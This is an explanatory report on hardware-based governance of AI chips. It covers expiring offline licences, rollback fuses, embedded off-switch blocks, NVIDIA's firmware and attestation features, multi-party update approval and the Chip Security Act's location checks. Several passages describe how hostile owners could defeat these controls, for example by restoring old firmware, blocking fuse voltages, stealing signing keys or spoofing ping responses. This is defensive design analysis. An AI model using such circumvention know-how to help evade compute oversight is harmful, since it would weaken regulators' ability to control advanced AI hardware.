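
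Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, and the following month Nvidia removed the mining limit from its RTX 30-series cards in driver 522.25. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to 103 million guesses per second. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thought the limit had still made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners.

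Nvidia's task was hard because its driver had to distinguish mining from every other use of the card. Petrie argues that offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, since the chip only has to count how much it computes. An offline licence also expires, unlike the faulty driver.

### How an offline licence works

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that a regulator signs for one chip. It contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of *clock cycles*, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time the chip spends in use.

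After secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip goes through four steps:

1. It searches its memory for a valid licence that it hasn't used.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

A licence must pass several tests in the first step. The chip ID must match, or an owner could use one licence on thousands of chips. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice. The allowance must be a sensible figure, so a negative number fails. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The chipmaker's signature on the firmware stops the owner from replacing that key.

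Chips don't need a network connection to receive licences. The owner of an isolated data centre can collect the chip IDs, email them to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends licences of this kind because a chip can check them locally and slow down or stop when they run out.

If the chip kept its record of used licences in ordinary flash storage, an owner could restore an old copy of the record as easily as an old rollback counter. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences in spare fuses. The chip should also read the fuse back before it adds anything to the meter. Otherwise an owner could block the voltage that burns fuses, as some Xbox 360 owners did, and use the same licence at every start.

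A chip without secure memory could instead create a random number each time it starts and have the regulator sign it. An old signature wouldn't match the new number, so the chip wouldn't need to save anything between restarts. But the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

### Fuses and the length of a licence

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last

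10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A chip in constant use for five years would need 268 of these licences, and a fuse to record each one. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses. With fewer fuses, each licence has to last longer:

| Spare fuses | One licence every | Cycles in each licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
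| 268 | 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ |
| 1,825 | 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

In practice the fuses would probably run out sooner. If the maker used three copies of each fuse for reliability, as Caliptra's designers recommend for some counters, 100 fuses would record only 33 licences, so each would have to last 55 days.

Restarts also use up licences, because the meter loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. A chip that restarts every 30 days would need two 18-day licences between restarts, so 100 fuses would last about four years instead of five. With weekly restarts, they would last less than two years. Petrie notes that the chip could keep its allowance through a restart if it had rewritable secure memory, but fuses can't be rewritten.

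Running out of licence fuses is worse than running out of rollback fuses. A chip still accepts ordinary updates after its rollback counter reaches its maximum, but if it couldn't record another licence it would have to stop working permanently, unless the maker had given it another way to continue.

### Turning expiry into a forced update

To force an update, the regulator has to make it a condition of the next licence, because flawed firmware accepts a new licence just as fixed firmware does.

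Petrie wants the chip to attest to its rollback counter and to the licences it has used. Suppose firmware version 7 has a flaw and the maker fixes it in version 8. The regulator could then follow a simple rule:

1. The owner installs version 8, and the chip raises its rollback counter to 8.
2. The chip signs a report containing the counter and the number of its last licence.
3. The regulator checks the report and signs a new licence only if the counter is at least 8.

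The report has to include the counter as well as the version the chip is running. Otherwise an owner could install version 8, collect the licence and then go back to version 7 to use it. Petrie wasn't sure existing chips include the counter in their reports, but hoped makers could add it.

The design would also allow a cruder method that Petrie doesn't discuss. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so version 8 could contain a new one. The regulator could then sign all later licences with the matching private key. Version 7 would reject those licences, much as an old pay-TV card can't decrypt broadcasts after a key change. The regulator wouldn't have to trust a report from the chip.

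Either method takes time to work. Suppose the maker needs 30 days to fix a published flaw, and the regulator gives owners another 14 days to install the fix. Licences last 18 days, and owners may keep one spare. An owner who has just started one licence and collects another on the last of those 14 days can run the old firmware for 36 more days, or until 80 days after the flaw was published. If the chip had only ten spare fuses and used six-month licences, the owner could run it for more than 400 days under the same rules.

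Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but they use up fuses faster and leave honest owners less time to deal with a lost connection or a mistake at the regulator's office. If a regulator stopped issuing licences on the day a flaw became public, before there was a fix, it would shut down everyone's hardware.

### Stockpiles and chips already sold

Owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving a report that the chip has used its earlier ones. The regulator still has to decide how many spares to allow, since a chip with none would halt whenever a delivery was late.

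The licences in this design contain a number of cycles and no calendar date, so an unused one stays valid indefinitely. The 80 days in the example are days of running time. The owner could switch the chips off and save the last 36 days for later, or run half the chips at a time so that the 36 days last for 72.

Chips sold before the scheme started are a bigger problem. Their firmware doesn't check for a licence, so the owner can keep using them by declining the update that would add the check. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that many types of chip already in use can't get offline licensing at all, because they lack the firmware it would build on. Those chips would stay outside the scheme for as long as they remain useful.

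O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that the pool of existing chips keeps growing while the work is delayed, so they consider methods that can reach those chips especially valuable. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, covers a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

New chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip required licences, the older chips would provide at most a quarter of the total after 20 months, and about 6% after 40. But their owners could still do as much computing as before.

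### When the break removes the licence check

With the security module that CNAS proposes, users "would have no choice but to update" after someone found a flaw. This is true for some flaws. Suppose the firmware checks licences and also limits how many chips can work together, and an owner finds a way around that limit. The licence check still works, so the owner has to install the fix before the licences run out.

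An owner looking for flaws would much rather find one in the licence check, because a chip that skips the check doesn't need licences, and the regulator then gains nothing by withholding them. In Petrie's first design, the chip's firmware contains the check, the meter and the command to halt, so an attacker who can run their own code there could skip the check, stop the meter or disable the halt. Petrie lists these attacks and says that the defences against some of them depend on how the maker builds the system.

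Expiry doesn't make a halted chip safe either. The chip stops computing, but it still starts the old firmware and reads any licence file the owner gives it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A dealer could buy expired chips cheaply and store them until someone published a way to attack them. Only a raised rollback counter would prevent this, and those chips don't have the update that raises it.

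Felten's model of film discs gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the earlier example, with a break every 360 days and chips that lose most of their value over three years, the restrictions held about 80% of the time with prompt fixes and for 25% of the chip's value without any. Now suppose that half of all breaks remove the licence check. One of these comes along every 720 days on average and frees the chip permanently, so the restrictions hold for at most

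720 / (720 + 1,095) ≈ 40%

of its value. If only one break in ten removes the check, the upper limit is 77%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but attackers would be trying to raise it.

Licences would still help against people who get hold of a chip later. If an honest company has installed every update, a thief who steals its chips can't use a break that those updates fixed, and the chips stop working when their licences run out.

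They would also put pressure on an owner who wants to cheat without being noticed. CNAS distinguishes attackers who want to avoid being caught from those who don't care. An owner who removes the licence check and stops requesting licences gives the regulator a good reason to send inspectors. To avoid suspicion, the owner has to keep requesting licences, and after the next fix each request must include a report that the counter has been raised. The owner then has to either raise the counter, which makes the break unusable, or forge the report.

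If the chip's attestation key depends on its firmware version, as on AMD's server processors, a break in version 7 doesn't provide the key for version 8. The owner would need a second, probably harder break to get that key. But this works only if someone is willing to inspect the site and the owner will let them in. A government that openly seizes the chips has no reason to send reports to anyone.

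### Thousands of separate checks

The 2025 design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is meant to make the licence check much harder to remove. Instead of one check in the firmware, the chip would have thousands of small security blocks built into its circuits. Each block works independently:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
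3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

That part might be adding numbers, or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. These jobs are simple, but the chip produces wrong results if some of its blocks stop doing them. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging their logic. The firmware only carries messages between the blocks and the outside world, so an attacker who controls it can't give the blocks an allowance.

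Petrie estimates that each block would need about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, to check a signature. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Old licences would be useless because the random numbers practically never repeat. If each of the 10,000 blocks on a million chips used two licences a day for five years, the chance of a new number matching any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

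Resetting the allowance at power-on could also help enforce updates. An owner who showed the authority patched firmware, got a licence and then switched the chip off to restore the old version would lose the allowance. But the blocks don't detect which firmware the chip is running, and Petrie leaves the rules for granting licences to others. The authority would need a single report covering both the firmware version and the blocks' random numbers. Otherwise the owner could combine a report from an updated chip with random numbers from an outdated one.

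Protection against physical attacks depends on the blocks failing independently. The attack on the Xbox One needed only two faults to succeed together, and that took about 10,000 attempts. A thousand independent faults at those odds would almost never all succeed in one attempt. But a disturbance in a shared power supply could affect many blocks at once. Petrie suggests having the blocks run their checks at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they notice interference.

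Copying the same block 10,000 times does nothing against a mistake in its design. If a badly formed licence fools one block, it will fool all of them, and the attacker only has to send it 10,000 times. That would be a class break inside a single chip, and m in the cost formula would be close to zero again. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block:

- Some would combine their own ID with a counter instead of using a random number. With daily licences, the counter would need about 2,000 one-time bits for five years.
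- Some would share a secret key with the authority, in case quantum computers break the usual signature methods.
- Some would use no cryptography. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a monthly licence would have to contain 50 that the block picked at random.

In the last type, up to half of the 50 secret bits would be known after five years. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits, which takes up to 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or a little over a year if the block waits one second between attempts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest similarly mixing designs across whole chips, so that a break in one design would unlock only some of the chips.

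A more basic difficulty is that nobody can update the circuit blocks. Someone can exploit a flaw in a firmware licence check to remove the check, but the maker can fix the flaw on any chip whose owner still cooperates. The circuits are much harder to bypass, but a flaw in them lasts as long as the chip, like a mistake in a boot ROM. The authority's public key can't be changed either, so if someone steals the matching private key, every chip with that public key will permanently accept forged licences. Petrie proposes requiring several signatures and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage.

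Another weakness, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. An alternative design puts all enforcement in one separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect physically but brings back a single point of failure.

### What exists so far

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a team could produce a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a more robust version in six. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware-enforced licences and embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they were technically plausible but had no working prototypes. The embedded off-switch blocks exist only as a design, based on published sizes for their parts.

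Some of the parts are in commercial use. Intel On Demand lets customers pay to unlock processor features after purchase. The research organisation RAND cited this as a precedent for its version of offline licensing, in which a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. But Intel's customers have much less to gain from breaking the lock than the owner of a restricted AI chip would. O'Gara and colleagues call for rigorous tests of existing counters and secure memory because these were designed with other attackers in mind.

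CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure hardware for this purpose, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If a company started in December 2026, its chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. CNAS proposes starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then adding hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, and eventually hardware that resists tampering.

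The most detailed hardware work of 2026 concerns the penalty for lacking a licence. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) used a software simulation of an Nvidia A100 to test ways to slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, one of the chip's shared memories, to an eighth reduced the speed of prompt processing by 80% but barely affected the speed of answer generation. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation, so a regulator who wanted to slow both would need both controls.

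Deadlines could be easier to enforce if chips that missed an update were slowed instead of shut off. Intel and Microsoft delayed withdrawing trust from outdated machines partly because they feared cutting off honest customers. A regulator might act sooner if a company that missed the deadline kept a fifth of its computing power. The penalty would still be serious, since 10,000 chips would do the work of 2,000.

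Ma and Forzani also like that their controls can target particular kinds of work. Nvidia's experience with miners is a reason for caution, because people who know what a limit detects can rearrange their work to avoid it. The simulation doesn't address a hostile owner removing the check, because Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip.

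## What current AI chips can enforce and who controls their updates

Most plans for licensing AI chips would build on security features that the chips already have. NVIDIA's data-centre chips check the signature on their firmware, have some protection against the installation of old versions, and can attest to what they are running. NVIDIA developed the newest of these features for *confidential computing*, which protects a cloud customer's data from whoever runs the server. A hostile owner that runs its own software has no cloud customer whose security requirements it must meet.

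### Firmware checks on Hopper and Blackwell chips

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card with a Hopper-generation H100 chip, describes a separate controller called the CEC (NVIDIA, 2024). The CEC checks the card's firmware before letting the main chip start. It also provides rollback protection, key revocation and attestation, and can install updates without going through the server's operating system.

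The main chip does some checking itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell chips contain a small security processor that starts from an unchangeable boot ROM as soon as the power comes on, then checks the signature on the next piece of firmware.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together more of the boot sequence from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer and messages they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and an H100. On a card with a CEC, both the CEC and the boot ROM check the security processor's firmware, so forged firmware has to pass both checks. But a flaw in the boot ROM could be as permanent as the one in the Nintendo Switch.

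Some of the firmware isn't stored on the card. Gu and colleagues found that, at every start, the driver on the host computer supplies the firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the chip. An owner who keeps an old driver therefore also keeps the old firmware, unless the chip rejects it. The kernel documentation describes a signature check when this firmware is loaded, but no version check.

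Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say that both generations should withstand rollback attacks in confidential computing mode, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". They don't explain where the chip stores its minimum firmware version or when NVIDIA raises it. For customers using confidential computing, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that downgrading from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the chip rejects the older version, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong.

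The H100 NVL brief lists rollback protection as part of the card and mentions no setting for turning it on, so it is probably on by default. But a rollback counter protects a chip only if the maker raises the counter, and many Android phone makers failed to do so.

Even cards of the same model can differ in their security features. NVIDIA sold versions of the A100 and five other cards from the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper, without a CEC controller during a shortage of the part. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost key revocation, firmware attestation and updates that bypass the operating system. NVIDIA expected the remaining protections to be enough for most customers. If a firmware-signing key leaked, these cards would apparently have no way to stop accepting it.

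### What an H100 can prove

Each H100 has its own identity key in its fuses, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for that key. The chip signs its reports with a second key. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives this second key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, much as in the DICE scheme, so a flaw in one firmware release shouldn't expose the next release's key.

But the identity key doesn't change with the firmware, and it signs the certificate for each attestation key. Anyone who extracted it could presumably certify a key for firmware that the chip isn't running. This would be much like losing the root seed on AMD's Milan processors, and the only remedy would be to revoke the chip's certificate.

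NVIDIA revokes a certificate by marking it as revoked in an online service that verifiers are supposed to consult. A verifier at an isolated site can check reports locally, but NVIDIA warns that the revocation data there may be out of date. Revocation presumably doesn't stop the chip from computing.

The report contains the firmware and driver versions and 64 records, each with a fingerprint of some firmware or setting. The verifier compares the fingerprints with a list that NVIDIA publishes. Gu and colleagues don't mention a rollback counter in their account of the report, although one of the 64 records might cover it. Petrie's licensing scheme would need the counter's value.

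Owners can also leave confidential computing off, since the host computer controls the setting. When it is on, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the chip as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can do this, but users can also do it by hand (NVIDIA, 2025). That is reasonable when users are protecting their own data, but a licence check would not work if the owner could mark it as passed.

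The same notes give minimum firmware versions for confidential computing on the H100, H200 and B200, and on the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. An owner who doesn't want confidential computing can ignore these minimums.

A regulator who wanted to use the reports would depend heavily on NVIDIA, which certifies the chips, publishes the expected fingerprints and revokes stolen keys. For the external security controllers, NVIDIA doesn't support certificates from anyone else.

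### Fixes that wait for the operator

NVIDIA regularly fixes flaws in the firmware around its AI chips. Its *Security Bulletin* (September 2025) concerns the management controllers that operators use to run DGX and HGX servers remotely. Its *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists security updates for a Blackwell server.

Flaws also turn up in low-level firmware on NVIDIA's smaller machines. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* describes fourteen flaws in a desktop AI computer, at least one of them critical. Several were in a component called SROOT, and some of those might let an attacker run code. The DGX Spark isn't a data-centre accelerator, so this is only weak evidence about the H100 or B200.

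In each case NVIDIA publishes the fix and the owner decides whether to install it. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* tells operators of B200 servers to restart the system after installation to activate new firmware for the graphics processors, and to cut the power to the whole machine to activate new firmware for the external security controllers. An owner can avoid an update by skipping these steps.

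### The dispute over kill switches

Anyone who could force chip owners to install new firmware would have a lot of power, because firmware controls nearly everything a chip does. They could use it to fix a vulnerability, slow the chip down, disable it permanently or copy the owner's data. The signature on an update proves who approved it but doesn't reveal what the update does.

Making a chip spy on a careful owner is harder than disabling it. Stolen data has to leave the building, which an isolated data centre can prevent, but isolation can't stop a chip from halting itself.

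NVIDIA already has half of this power, since its chips run only firmware that it has signed. Owners have the other half because they choose what to install. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues for leaving things this way. It denies that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors and gives several reasons why they never should:

- A built-in way to disable chips would be a single point of failure for hospitals, air-traffic systems and everyone else who uses them, and a gift to hackers.
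- The US government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, which encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust.
- Features such as remotely wiping a lost phone are optional and under the user's control. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

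The first argument is the strongest. If a regulator could shut down a million chips with one command, anyone who stole the regulator's key could do the same. Expiring licences do not need a remote command, but the chips would still stop if the regulator went offline for long enough or a government official withheld licences from a whole country.

The Clipper Chip is a less exact precedent because it gave the government access to people's messages, while a licence check needs no access to the owner's data. But it is still a fair warning that designers easily make mistakes in this kind of system.

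NVIDIA's point about consent is right for ordinary customers but doesn't help much with smugglers, who would never agree to a restriction. NVIDIA has also restricted its own customers before, with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Buyers couldn't switch it off, although NVIDIA announced it in advance and never used it to disable a card remotely.

Chinese officials have worried, by contrast, that such controls might already exist. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. A suspicious government mostly has to take NVIDIA's word that there are none, because the company hasn't published what most of its control registers do. When Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in confidential mode, 1,042 returned a nonzero value. They asked NVIDIA to explain why those locations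 remain readable. These results aren't evidence of a backdoor.

### Updates that several parties must approve

One answer to this distrust is to stop any company or government from changing the firmware alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would add a separate "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and check this against agreed rules, such as a limit on the total computing in one training run. A sealed enclosure would protect it from tampering.

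Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so outsiders can check it for backdoors and deliberate flaws. The processor would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group of stakeholders approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could change the rules for approving later ones.

Suppose the group has five members, each with its own signing key. The chip stores the five public keys and the number of approvals it requires. When an update arrives, the chip counts the valid signatures from different members and installs the update if there are at least that many.

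The required number involves a trade-off. If it is low, thieves need to steal only a few keys to forge an update. If it is high, a few members can block a fix by refusing to sign or by taking too long. For illustration, suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, each member has a 10% chance of failing to approve an urgent fix in time, and all of these events are independent:

| Approvals needed | Chance that thieves can forge an update | Chance that an urgent fix fails |
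|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Rival governments don't refuse at random, so requiring three out of five votes is a worse compromise than it looks on these numbers. If two blocs had two votes each and a neutral country had the fifth, the neutral country would decide every dispute and become an obvious target for bribery and hacking. Each bloc would probably demand a veto instead. A veto would protect each bloc from the other's updates, but it would also let either one block a fix and leave every chip with a known flaw.

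A government with a vote on whether to fix the flaw could also have a motive to vote against fixing it, if its spies had secretly found the flaw and were using it to get around the limits.

A single stolen key is a smaller problem because the members can approve an update that replaces it, as long as the thieves have too few keys to approve updates themselves. The key's real owner still has a copy and can sign this update too. But if updates required all five signatures and one member *lost* its key, the chips would never accept another update.

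Chips that don't receive a replacement key would keep trusting the stolen one. Thieves could collect keys over several years, and the oldest chips would be the first to accept a forgery.

Shared approval works least well for urgent fixes. To review an update properly, members have to read the new code before signing it, and the change will often show them where the flaw is. One of those members may be a hostile owner's government, which would then know about the flaw before anyone had installed the fix. Each extra day of review would leave the chips vulnerable for longer.

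Petrie and Aarne's design would let the stakeholders set a lower approval threshold for security fixes than for new rules. But both are code, and firmware that interprets the rules can also bypass them, so whoever can approve a "fix" could use it to change the rules in practice. An emergency fix could expire after 30 days unless the other stakeholders approved it, but if it expired, the chip would have to return to the flawed version or stop working.

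Shared signing also doesn't make the owner install an approved update, so the system would still need something like an offline licence.

NVIDIA's objection also partly applies to FlexHEG. To stop an owner who doesn't mind being caught, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently when it detects tampering. No outsider sends a command, but a false alarm would still destroy an expensive processor, so one of their design goals is to keep false alarms rare.

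They hoped to have the system in large data centres by 2027, but estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to replace older chips in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the replacement would happen between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Parts that a third party could add to existing chips might be ready sooner but would be easier to remove.

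### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a much narrower requirement in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to places such as China. The act concerns where a chip is and doesn't limit what its owner computes.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes several passages from the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages are useful on their own. They define a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or periodic site inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so it could satisfy the Act without imposing any firmware requirements.

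The committee's version also gave the government more time than the original bill of May 2025:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Require reports of diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
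| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until four years after the Act became law, if at all. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before an inspection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said in technical discussions that "of course we can do this" (interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's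 Doubts*, 2026).

They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster supports the bill, so he has a reason to stress the point. His account is still believable, because in December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. But a tool for willing customers is easier to build than one that works against smugglers. NVIDIA could therefore be right that tracking is possible, while the association is right that nobody has tested it against serious opposition.

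Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always approves. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The tracking requirement was therefore not yet law, and its wording may differ from the committee's version.

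A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Any Blackwell chips that reached China during the ban would then be smuggled, and owners of smuggled chips are the least likely to cooperate with tracking.

### What a location check needs from firmware

The strictest mechanism under discussion is a *ping*. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the response, but not nearer.

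*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by three researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that pings, with inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust and feasible approach. The researchers think the cost would be significant but manageable. They warn that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and they expect the checks mainly to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

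They recommend letting companies try different methods before the government picks one. A single organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales. A certified third party should run the servers, so that the chipmaker at least would not have to report its own customers.

A ping-based location check works only if the chip's signing key stays secret. If a firmware flaw exposed the key, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer with a copy of the key near the approved address and use the chip in another country. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 extracted Intel's attestation keys, not NVIDIA's, but they show what an attacker can do with stolen keys. Location checks therefore need updates, rollback protection and key revocation as much as licences do.

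They put much less pressure on the owner to install those updates. A chip that stops responding can keep computing, so the worst immediate consequence is an inspection, which is unlikely to happen to a smuggler in China. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. That would be closer to the schemes that make a chip stop working when its owner refuses an update.

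None of the passages Rehman quotes would require the owner of a chip that is already abroad to install a security update. The main duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An older chip might therefore come under the Act when its owner sells it, but not while it stays where it is. Even when the chip is sold, an inspection might satisfy the Act without an update.

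The basic mechanism must also use only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. If someone broke it a year later, the quoted text would require companies to report failures and tampering, and would allow them reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism. The quoted provisions go no further toward requiring renewal, and they set no deadline for the repair.
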